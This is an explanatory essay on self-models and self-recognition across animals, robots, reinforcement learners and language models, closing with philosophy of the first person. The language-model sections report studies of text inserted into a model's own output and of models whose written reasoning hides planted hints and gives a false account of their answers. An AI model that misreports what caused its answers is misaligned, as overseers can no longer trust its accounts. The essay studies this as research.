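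A made-up game shows how quickly a good player can work out which figure they control. Four identical figures stand on a grid. One obeys the player's keys, and the other three each move in a random direction at every turn. If the player presses "up", they can rule out any figure that doesn't move up. Each random figure has a 1/4 chance of moving up anyway, so the player has a (3/4)³, or 42%, chance of knowing the answer after one press. After three presses, the chance is (63/64)³, or about 95%. Each press is an experiment, and the player needs to remember which key they pressed to interpret the result.

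A reinforcement learner can score without doing this. Many learn a value Q(s, k), the total reward they can expect after pressing key k when the screen shows s. Suppose two identical figures stand one step to the left and one step to the right of a coin. The program controls one of them, chosen at random each game. The sequence "right, left, left" always collects the coin. If the program controls the left-hand figure, the first press reaches the coin. If it controls the right-hand figure, the first press moves it away and the next two bring it back to the coin.

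A player who noticed which figure had moved would need exactly as many presses as the fixed sequence takes, so the program earns no extra reward for learning to do this. But the fixed sequence fails if the figures start somewhere else, while a player who has found their figure can head for the coin from any starting position. This fits the researchers' suggestion that self-orienting lets people adapt to new settings.

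In many ordinary games, the player's figure always looks the same. A program can learn to press "right" whenever a yellow shape is to the left of the coin, without representing that its key presses move the shape. Some programs receive only the last few images and no record of the keys they pressed. If several figures are moving, the images alone don't show which one the program controls. A fly avoids this problem because its brain keeps a copy of its movement commands.

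The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because adults come to the games after a lifetime of controlling their own bodies, while a reinforcement learner typically starts with no experience. The study is therefore good evidence that standard training doesn't reliably produce self-orienting, but not that these programs are incapable of it.

### Newer agents

ecosyste.ms' *304-self-orienting-in-human-and-machine-learning* lists code for running the same games with another reinforcement learner, but gives no scores. More recent experiments have tested related abilities in agents that run on large language models, which bring a great deal of knowledge from their training.

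*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on grid games and asked them for the coordinates of their own figure. The smallest model failed entirely, and the larger ones gave more exact answers but still did poorly. Even so, agents using these models won about a third of their runs of the easiest game. This seems to be another case of scoring without knowing where one is, but the models may simply be bad at counting rows and columns. A model that miscounts could still use the fact that the exit is to its right. The game also labelled the models' figure, so they had to locate it but did not have to work out which one it was.

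A simulated body makes the problem more obvious. *HumanCLAW* (2026) reports on nine vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In 5,473 episodes, the agent saw and acknowledged its target, but in 68% of them it failed to get within 20 centimetres and stop. In about a fifth of these failures, the agent reached the target but kept going. In another 14%, it was stuck against an obstacle and kept issuing commands to walk forwards. The comparator described earlier would catch the second mistake, because it would predict that walking changes the view, and the view stays the same.

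*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) uses the task most similar to the self-orienting games. Its agents see a simulated room from a first-person view but can't see the colour of their own bodies. An agent has to find an unlabelled mirror, work out its own colour and go to the matching cube. In other versions, the mirror is missing, the instructions give the wrong colour, up to six other agents share the room, or objects partly hide the reflection. In this last version, the agent states its colour instead of choosing a cube. The table shows the proportion of correct answers for five of the eight models.

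| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other agents | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The version without a mirror serves as a control, because an agent there has no visual evidence of its colour and can succeed only through guesses or unintended clues. Without the mirror, Qwen's score fell from 0.71 to 0.14, which is good evidence that it had been using its reflection. Claude still scored 0.52, so its 0.91 with the mirror overstates what it learned from the reflection. Claude also stated a colour before seeing any evidence in every run without a mirror.

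The version with other agents is the most relevant here, because the player should have to find the reflection that moves when it does. Gemini did best, at 0.71, but it had gained almost nothing from the mirror when it was alone. Some of the other agents could also have the same colour as the player, and a player that mistook one of those for itself would still choose the right cube. The published error margins imply about 21 runs for each score, so 0.71 and 0.67 differ by a single run. These results suggest that some models can use a reflection to learn about themselves, but don't show that they identify it by its movement. Models released since then may do better.

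### What happens when designers add a self-model?

In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Nick Haber and colleagues gave a simulated agent a self-model to guide its curiosity. One network, the world model, learned to predict the effects of the agent's actions in a room containing objects. A second network, which they called the self-model, learned to predict how large the world model's errors would be. The agent favoured actions with large expected errors. For example, if the expected error is 0.1 for turning around and 0.8 for pushing a ball, the agent pushes the ball. Once the world model has learned how balls move, the expected error for pushing them falls and the agent favours other actions.

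The agents first learned about their own movement and then attended to the objects, though nobody rewarded them for doing so. Their world models became better than those of control agents that acted at random, so the added network improved exploration. It represented where the agent's predictions were likely to fail, which is information about the agent, but not about its body or which events it had caused. An agent with this kind of curiosity could also watch television static forever, because its predictions of the static would never improve.

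Other experiments have networks predict their own activity. Premakumar, Graziano and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict their own internal states. If h is a network's internal state and ĥ is its prediction, the training reduces

total error = classification error + w × (ĥ − h)²

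where w sets the importance of self-prediction. Compared with networks that only classified, the self-predicting networks had a narrower spread of connection strengths and were simpler on other measures too. The effect appeared in several network designs and three classification tasks, and it grew as the researchers increased w.

Premakumar and colleagues explain that a network can improve its self-predictions by becoming easier to predict. If a unit's activity is unpredictably 0 or 10, equally often, the best guess is 5, with a squared error of 25. If the network shrinks those values to 0 and 1, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is only 0.25. The error falls a hundredfold, although the network is no better at predicting which of the two values will occur. A network can improve this way only when it predicts itself, because it can't simplify the photographs it has to classify. But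 engineers often simplify networks by penalising strong connections, without any self-model, so the benefit of simplicity doesn't show that a network needs one.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict how changes to its own structure will affect what it can do. Researchers often make such changes themselves, switching off part of a network to find out what it does. The network's task is closer to a robot testing its legs than to passive self-prediction, though the designers still provide the interventions and require the predictions.

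### A model of one's own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's *attention schema theory* holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, called an *attention schema*. For example, if an agent sees clearly only inside a small movable spotlight, it helps to know where the spotlight is now when moving it to a ball.

*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that compared agents with and without a built-in schema recording the position and extent of their attention spotlight. Only the agents with the schema learned to control their attention well. But the schema gave them information that the others might have lacked, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would develop such a model on its own.

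Graziano also thinks that a model of one's own attention, or attention schema, helps in understanding other people's attention. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) found that agents with a schema were better at categorising the attention of other agents. Pairs of agents with a schema were also better at painting a scene together, which required them to predict each other. The improvement was specific to tasks that involved judging or predicting another agent's attention, which counts against the main alternative explanation, that the schema made the networks more complex and therefore more capable in general.

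The agents with a schema also paid attention in ways that other agents could categorise more easily. Premakumar and colleagues' result suggests a reason, since a network that becomes easier for itself to predict may also become easier for others.

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of adding an attention schema to groups of reinforcement learners. The best performers used the schema as an internal control that carried information from one moment to the next, but the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

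### Self-models that nobody asked for

In the robots and most of these networks, a self-model appeared because designers built it in or trained the system to predict itself. The experiments show that a system can have a self-model without its survival being at stake, but they can't show whether it would form one without that design or training.

Patrick Krauss and colleagues (2025) looked for a self-model in an agent trained only to play and explore a video game. They trained separate small networks, called *probes*, to read the agent's position from its internal activity. The probes worked well enough that the researchers concluded the agent had formed a rudimentary self-model. But the agent's figure is visible on the screen, and the network may represent the figure's position the same way it represents a door's. A better test would be to fill the screen with identical figures and see whether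 the probes could still find the one the agent controlled.

An agent's task can also shape how it represents its position, without any instruction. In *Navigation task and action space*, a reinforcement learner could move relative to its own body, as in "turn left", or relative to a fixed map, as in "go north". It mostly used map-based movements to reach a fixed place among landmarks, and body-based movements in a task that involved aiming. The agent favored body-based movements only where they were useful, though using them is not the same as having a self-model.

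The 2024 attention-schema study provides a more direct test. Its agent learned to catch a simulated ball and had spare capacity that it could use for anything. The harder it was for the agent to keep track of its own attention, the more it used this capacity to represent where its attention was. The two security cameras differed in a similar way, since only one could predict better with information about what had moved it. The result supports the learning reading of the need claim, on which a learner acquires a self-model only if it improves results, and those results can be as trivial as catching a ball.

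The self-orienting games are consistent with this reading. They show that a learner may fail to acquire a self-representation that would help it, which the need claim allows. A counterexample would be a self-model that improved nothing the training rewarded, and none of these experiments found one.

The robots count against the broad version of Friston's suggestion, that a self-model becomes useful only when other agents are around, because a model of its own shape was useful even to a lone arm. The attention experiments fit a narrower version, since the schema in Farrell and colleagues' experiments helped specifically with understanding others.

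None of these systems evolved, so they are poor evidence about whether natural selection builds self-models only where they help. They are also poor evidence about whether minds use their self-models only when they need them. Bongard's robot, for example, revised its model when its predictions failed, but its designers had programmed it to.

Someone who thinks a self must have something at stake can accept every result and still deny that any of these machines has a self. A broken motor is a problem for the arm's owner, but it is hard to see how it could be bad for the arm.

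## Do language models tell their own actions from what they observe?

A robot's motor commands and camera images are different kinds of signal, so an engineer can easily keep them apart. In a language model, actions and observations are both text. The model generates one *token* at a time (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text so far, and rereads the whole text before generating the next. It therefore reads its own words in the same form as a user's question or a web page.

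In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind explained in *Shaking the foundations* how this can mislead a model that has learned to predict experts and then has to act in their place. The model treats its own guess as evidence about the world, just as it would treat an expert's choice. They called this *self-delusion*.

### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

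Suppose the model watches the expert open box 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The model is right to expect a prize. Now it has to open a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random and gets box 1. If it updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it again gives a prize probability 1, and it would have done the same for box 2. But its choice was an intervention, which carries no news about where the prize is:

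P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The model is like a person who presses a doorbell and then expects to find a caller.

Bad results don't always cure the delusion. A longer example in the paper has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, then

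P(machine 3 is best) = (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the expert's habits (0.6 and 0.1) drop out:

P(machine 3 is best) = (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

The probability started at 0.2, so a loss that should have lowered the model's confidence in machine 3 has raised it. The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three deluded players mostly played a wrong machine, while all three players that treated their choices as interventions found the best one.

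The fault requires a hidden common cause. In the box example, this is the prize's location, which determines both what the expert does and what the box contains but is missing from the recordings. If the model could read the location from a note on the table, its own choice would give it no further evidence about where the prize was, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The answers would also match if opening a box put the prize there, because the choice would then cause the result.

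What people write often depends on knowledge that the text doesn't show. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually checked, so a model that treats its own guess like a sentence a person wrote will take Maxwell's authorship as established and build on it. This may be one source of the confident false statements known as hallucinations.

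Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the model acts and an expert then reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the model continues from its own. The expert has to be available during training, because a recording can't show what would have followed a different choice.

### Practising on one's own outputs

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert. They invented a padlock with 15 switches, each either up or down. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five were random. Expert players knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves. A small model trained on their games could learn the ten fixed settings but had no way to know the other five. In the recorded games, the lock always opened once an expert had set those five, so the model learned to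 predict that it would also open after its own guesses.

The researchers then let the model play, marked its failed games as failures, and trained it further on these games. They measured delusion as the divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the true probability.

| Training | Delusion | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own | 0.177 | 17.1% |
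| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

Delusion fell about eightfold, but the model opened hardly any more locks. It had learned from its own games that its guesses often fail, but it had not learned the missing settings. The last row shows why learning from experts first was still worthwhile.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a fault that concerns the model's future actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who chooses three diamonds always wins. One who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later choices, and anyone else loses. If players choose at random, one in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart. Two thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will start with a heart two thirds of the time.

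That is a mistake, because this model would never lose after an opening diamond. Every winner who opened with a diamond chose two more, and the model would do the same. It opens as if a less competent player were going to make the remaining moves. After one round of training on its own winning games, it will open with a diamond half the time. This will rise to two thirds after a second round and four fifths after a third. In effect, the model learns how it plays, which is an implicit self-model. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of such training raised the average score of a model moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

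Both faults affect even a perfect predictor, so a bigger model or more recordings won't remove them. But the experiments used tiny models. Developers also now routinely train language models on their own outputs, so the analysis is most relevant to *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. Researchers would have to test directly whether a modern assistant treats its own words differently from other text.

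### A prediction from 2023

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) predicted that language models would eventually tell their own actions from what they observe. They thought the models already fitted the theory of active inference, except that the loop between acting and perceiving the results was open or very slow. A model's words affected its users and the internet, but developers trained a new model only about once a year, and little of what the old one had done fed into its training. They compared a model's failure to distinguish its outputs from its inputs with delusions of control.

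They expected developers to tighten the loop in three ways. A model's published text could end up in its successor's training data, its conversations with users could help train later versions, or it could learn continuously as it worked. They predicted that models would become more self-aware as the loop tightened.

A thought experiment illustrates their argument. A person watches the feeds from dozens of security cameras and has to find themselves on the screens. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would work much better. Similarly, facts about language models in the training data may help a model identify itself, but the effects of its own actions should help more.

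The prediction doesn't specify how much self-awareness to expect or how to measure it. A modest test would check whether models process their own text differently from other text, and whether training that involves acting increases the difference.

### More confident in its own words

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran such a test. They measured the *entropy* of a model's next-token predictions, which is their average surprise:

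H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens share it equally. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model trained to act as an assistant, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, which is equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens.

Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so the researchers also had five assistant models answer the same 20 prompts and then read their own and one another's answers. Each model was most confident when reading its own. The base version of Llama showed no such increase in confidence when reading the assistant version's text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

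The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 is available at several stages of training, so the prediction can be tested at each stage. The base model did not distinguish its own text from other models' text. After training on example conversations, it was more confident in its own text, but only where the format marked the text as the assistant's. Training on preferences between answers extended this effect to unmarked text, and reinforcement learning on the model's own answers widened the gap in confidence further.

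The last training stage fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction, but the earlier stages complicate it. The model didn't generate the example conversations or preference data used in those stages, so it began to distinguish its own text before it was trained on its own outputs. The earlier stages also didn't obviously reward this distinction. It may be a by-product, which would be a problem for the view that a learner acquires a self-model only if having one improves results. But a difference in confidence shows only self-distinction, which is much less than a self-model.

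The effect may not depend on authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks how surprising each incoming token is. Artificially raising this signal made the model's next prediction less certain, and lowering it made the prediction more certain. A model's own text is mostly predictable to it, so the signal could produce much of the effect without any record of who wrote what. An electric fish's brain likewise cancels predictable input, even when an experimenter rather than the fish causes that input.

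### Recognising one's own text

Asking a model directly whether it wrote something is a harder test. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has a model continue a passage from its first 128 characters, then later asks it to tell its own continuation from the human original. The model has no memory of writing its version, so it can rely only on statistical habits of style, much as a person might recognize a forgotten essay of their own by its overuse of semicolons.

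Studies conflict on whether language models can recognise their own text. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), two earlier studies found that models did so more often than chance, while a third tested ten models and found that they rarely did.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) searched 25 open models for a *self-index*, an internal mark that distinguishes the model's own messages in a conversation from other messages. This resembles an intervention tag. Each model was also asked who had written a message. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for others.

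| | Recognises its own messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has a self-index | 7 models | 6 models |
| Has no self-index | 0 models | 12 models |

If having a self-index were unrelated to recognising one's own messages, there would be about a 1 in 280 chance that all seven successful models had one, though the true odds are less striking because some of the models are related. The pattern suggests that a model needs a self-index to recognise its messages, but that having one isn't enough. Reasoning first didn't make up for the lack of a self-index, since the eight models that could reason but had no self-index claimed at most 8% of their own messages. Size didn't determine which models had a self-index either, as two models with 9 billion parameters had one throughout their layers and five with 27 to 36 billion had none.

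Chat software normally labels each message with its speaker, so a model's self-index could start as a copy of that label. The self-index would still be useful, but the model would have learned who was speaking from the format, much as a robot might learn which movements were its own from an engineer's log.

### Did you mean to say that?

Experimenters can write words into the assistant's side of a conversation, so that text the model didn't write is labelled as its own. This is called *prefilling*. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually apologised and called it an accident.

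Claude might have reached this verdict just by reading the text and noticing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether the verdict also depended on what Claude had been about to say, Lindsey used *concept injection*. Lindsey derived a pattern that represents bread by subtracting the model's average internal activity from its activity when someone asks about bread, then added this pattern to Claude's activity while it read the original sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional much more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

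Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The pattern for the forced word reduced apologies more than the pattern for another word did, but not when Lindsey added it after the forced answer. Claude's verdict therefore depended partly on its internal state before the answer. The comparator model of human movement includes a similar check.

The same result shows how the check can fail. Lindsey supplied both the apparent intention and the word, and Claude claimed the word as its own because they matched. Claude was like the bus passenger who forms the intention to turn left just before the driver does. The experiment is good evidence that Claude compares outputs with earlier internal states, but a match doesn't show that the state caused the output.

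Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama. In one case, they asked it to think of a food, forced its answer to begin "Haggis is", and asked whether someone had tampered with the beginning. Across the five topics in this test, Llama gave "prefilled", the answer that meant tampering, a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced its stored record of the question with one from a prompt that asked for the forced answer, such as haggis, the probability dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

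The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, so Llama must make the comparison only when a verdict is needed. The researchers interpret the stored record as an intention, but the record also contains the question, so a model that only checked whether the answer suited the question would behave the same way. Lindsey deals with this objection better by also checking that Claude could still copy the original sentence correctly.

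The internal surprise signal did not affect Llama's verdict, which stayed the same when the researchers transferred only the part of the change that involved this signal. Llama therefore seems to have one mechanism that makes it more confident in its own text and another for answering questions about authorship. Similarly, the cricket uses separate signals to protect its hearing and its wind sensors from its own song.

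### How often models notice

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice text inserted into their own output. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether one prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other answer into the model's reasoning, its current reply or an earlier reply. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written everything attributed to it, it noticed 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported one when there was none.

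Stronger prompting raised the detection rate for altered reasoning to 95%. But warning models in advance about tampering also made them mislabel more of their own text as not theirs.

Models could also return to their usual answer without identifying the insertion, as Claude did in 28% of cases when the insertion was in an earlier reply. When it was at the start of the current reply, in 28% of cases Claude identified the text as foreign but still went along with it. Steady preferences can therefore return a model to its usual answer without any judgement about authorship, and a model that judges authorship correctly may still not act on that judgement.

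Some of the apparent self-recognition relied on superficial clues. In transcripts of programming work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost every attempt as not its own, including most of its own successes. The testing software had also left hidden formatting marks in some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these marks as a clue, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

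A better-controlled test replaced individual replies in otherwise identical conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an 80% chance of ranking a random altered reply as more suspicious than a random original, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the altered replies, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Companies have since released stronger models, so these rates may be out of date.

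### Knowing one's own habits

Language models can sometimes describe their own tendencies without being told about them. Lindsey summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to make risky choices and then asked about its attitude to lotteries. It described itself as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to give randomly chosen weights to the features of options. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

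Models could do this without anything like looking inward. Training that makes risk more prominent in everything a model does could change both its choices and the words it uses about itself. A later experiment fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues (not the group that studied prefilling) produced the risky behaviour by adding a single learned pattern to a model's activity, and the model could still report its tendency.

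To test whether models have special access to themselves, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first. The first did better, even though the second had learned from examples of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for this, they found no further advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another of their tests, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

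*Strangers to Themselves* tested twelve models from six laboratories on nine benchmarks. It compared each model's descriptions of its own behaviour with predictions based on other models' behaviour, and concluded that the self-descriptions are generic. Such descriptions can be accurate because much of their content is true of most models. More capable models did no better.

Even accurate self-knowledge may not affect what a model does. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) discusses MIRROR, a benchmark that tested sixteen models from eight laboratories. The models couldn't reliably predict how well they would do on tasks that combined several skills, and they often failed to use what they knew about their own reliability when choosing actions.

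Models can also be wrong about why they gave an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the questions. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. In the rest, the written reasoning was a false account of what caused the answer.

### Is it only learned talk?

Training data is full of people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so a model could produce convincing reports about itself without examining itself. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because it learned to in training. Better evidence is a report that changes when an experimenter changes the internal state it describes, provided the model can't work out the change from its own text.

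Lindsey's main experiment meets this standard. Lindsey again used concept injection, but this time told Claude that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In about 20% of trials, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed a thought and correctly named the concept before mentioning it in any other way. It never reported an injected thought in the 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain its reports.

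It failed in the other 80% of trials, though the injected concept sometimes still affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. Lindsey warns that the vivid details in successful reports, such as a thought feeling intrusive, may be invented.

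Training can teach a model to claim too little as well as too much. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. By default, the model reported only 0.3% of them, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

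With the document, false alarms hardly increased, and the model became better at naming which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, out of a maximum of about 3.2. The document could have encouraged the model to say "yes" more often, but that wouldn't explain either result. So a model's denial that it has noticed anything is poor evidence that it hasn't.

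These experiments rule out the view that everything a model says about itself is learned from its training data, because a model that detects an injected concept one time in five has some access to its own states. Most of what it tells users about itself may still come from that data.

The distinction between how a model talks about itself and how it is organised matters more when the model works as an agent over many steps. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that the underlying model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so software has to rebuild the agent's identity from stored notes. An agent might have its name in its context at one step, its role at the next and its privacy rules at a third. It would answer questions about each correctly, yet never have all three together when it decides whether to share a file.

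The same problem can arise with a record of the agent's own actions. If the software logs an edit on Monday but doesn't load that entry on Tuesday, the agent may mistake its own edit for someone else's, even if its model is very good at recognising its own messages within a conversation.

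## Does acting require a thought about oneself?

An agent that mistakes its own edit for someone else's makes the same mistake the philosopher John Perry once made in a supermarket. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar on the floor with his cart, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip round the counter. Perry finally realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

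Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But he changed what he was doing only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" *indexicals*, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in his belief *essential* because replacing it with any other term spoils the explanation of why he changed what he was doing.

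### Why no name can replace "I"

Suppose Perry had come to believe "John Perry is making a mess". This would have given him a reason to look in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store" has the same problem, because he would also have to believe "I am the only bearded philosopher in the store". The description could also be false of him, if he had shaved and forgotten, while "I am making a mess" was still true. Seeing himself might not have helped either. With a mirror at each end of the counter, Perry could have pointed at his own reflection, thought correctly "he is making a mess", and walked faster to catch the man he saw.

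"Now" has a similar role. A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon may still be sitting in his office at noon. He gets up when he comes to believe that it starts *now*.

Perry concludes that we should separate what a person believes from the state in which the person believes it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, and they will all check their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

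In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) removed ordinary ignorance from the problem by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is.

Lewis treats what a person believes about the world as a set of possible worlds, so learning a fact means ruling worlds out. The gods have ruled out every world but one, w, and each still has two possibilities left:

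(w, the god on the tallest mountain) or (w, the god on the coldest mountain)

If a god considers these two possibilities equally likely, he lacks one bit of information, and no further fact about the world can supply it. Lewis therefore proposes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. A god who believes that he lives on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself a property that the other god lacks, and no set of worlds corresponds to that property. Lewis calls such beliefs *de se*, meaning "about oneself".

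Sceptics reply that people often fail to connect two ways of thinking about one thing. Someone can admire Cicero and despise Tully without knowing that both names belong to the same man. Torre and Weber answer in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can clear up this confusion but not, on its own, the *de se* kind. Learning that Cicero is Tully is enough to resolve the first, but the gods already know all such facts and still don't know which god each of them is.

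Lewis's example shows more about knowledge than about action. One god throws manna and the other throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which he throws, but this doesn't seem to stop either of them from acting.

### Where the self never varies

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry argued that a thought can depend on something the thinker does not represent. People who never leave their time zone or deal with anyone outside it can correctly say that it is three o'clock without having any notion of time zones. What they say is true only relative to their zone, but they need not represent the zone because it never changes. By the same reasoning, a creature need not represent itself when the self its thoughts depend on never varies.

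Perry (1998), in *The Self*, uses a story about the philosopher Ernst Mach to show how this could work. Mach got on a bus, saw a scruffy man at the far end and thought him a shabby pedagogue, not realising that he was looking into a mirror. To find out whether that man had lint on his vest, Mach would have walked over to look, but to check his own vest he only had to lower his head. Looking down tells people only about themselves, and brushing down the front cleans only the person doing it. A creature that always learned and acted in these ways would never need to identify itself as the one it was learning about or acting on.

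"Here" is less reliable than "I" for combining facts. Someone who thinks "Japanese is the official language here" in Tokyo on Tuesday and "Senator Stanford used to live near here" in Palo Alto on Friday can't combine the two thoughts, because the place has changed. Facts that a person learns about "I" can always be combined, because nobody becomes someone else.

Perry's argument is a version of the need claim that replaces survival with variation. It implies that a creature needs to represent something only if that thing can vary in a way that affects what the creature should do. The self does not vary, but who or what a piece of information is about does. For example, sugar on a supermarket floor could have come from any cart. Anderson and Perlis imagine a team of rescue robots that can directly access one another's beliefs. One believes that a train is rushing towards it, and another believes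 that it must keep still to avoid a tiger. If the robots have no way to mark whose belief is whose, the first might keep still in front of the train.

This is also why a person needs a notion of time zones to phone a cousin abroad, even without travelling. But people can have a notion they don't need, for example if they learn about time zones from a novel.

### Action without the first person

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, denying that action ever requires a first-person thought. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), they defend this view with the example of François, who is about to be shot. He believes that François is in danger and that François will be safe if he ducks under the table, and he wants François not to be shot. François ducks. The usual account adds the belief "I am François", but Cappelen and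 Dever think the explanation of his ducking is complete without it.

In another of their examples, Herman sees that his daughter Nora is in danger, believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, and closes it. His beliefs and desires are about Nora and the door, not about Herman.

Cappelen and Dever use the *action inventory*, the range of actions an agent can perform, to explain how an impersonal intention moves the right body. On their account, an agent has many intentions, such as that François duck or that the door be closed, and acts when one of them matches an action in its inventory. François's neighbour may also want François to duck, but ducking with François's body isn't in the neighbour's inventory.

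Cappelen and Dever argue that the agent doesn't have to notice the match and think "I can do that", because an action can depend on a fact without the agent representing that fact. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that a certain mathematical quantity, which depends on the ball's angle above the horizon, changes at a constant rate. Players' eyes and legs have to respond to this quantity, but few players have any beliefs about it.

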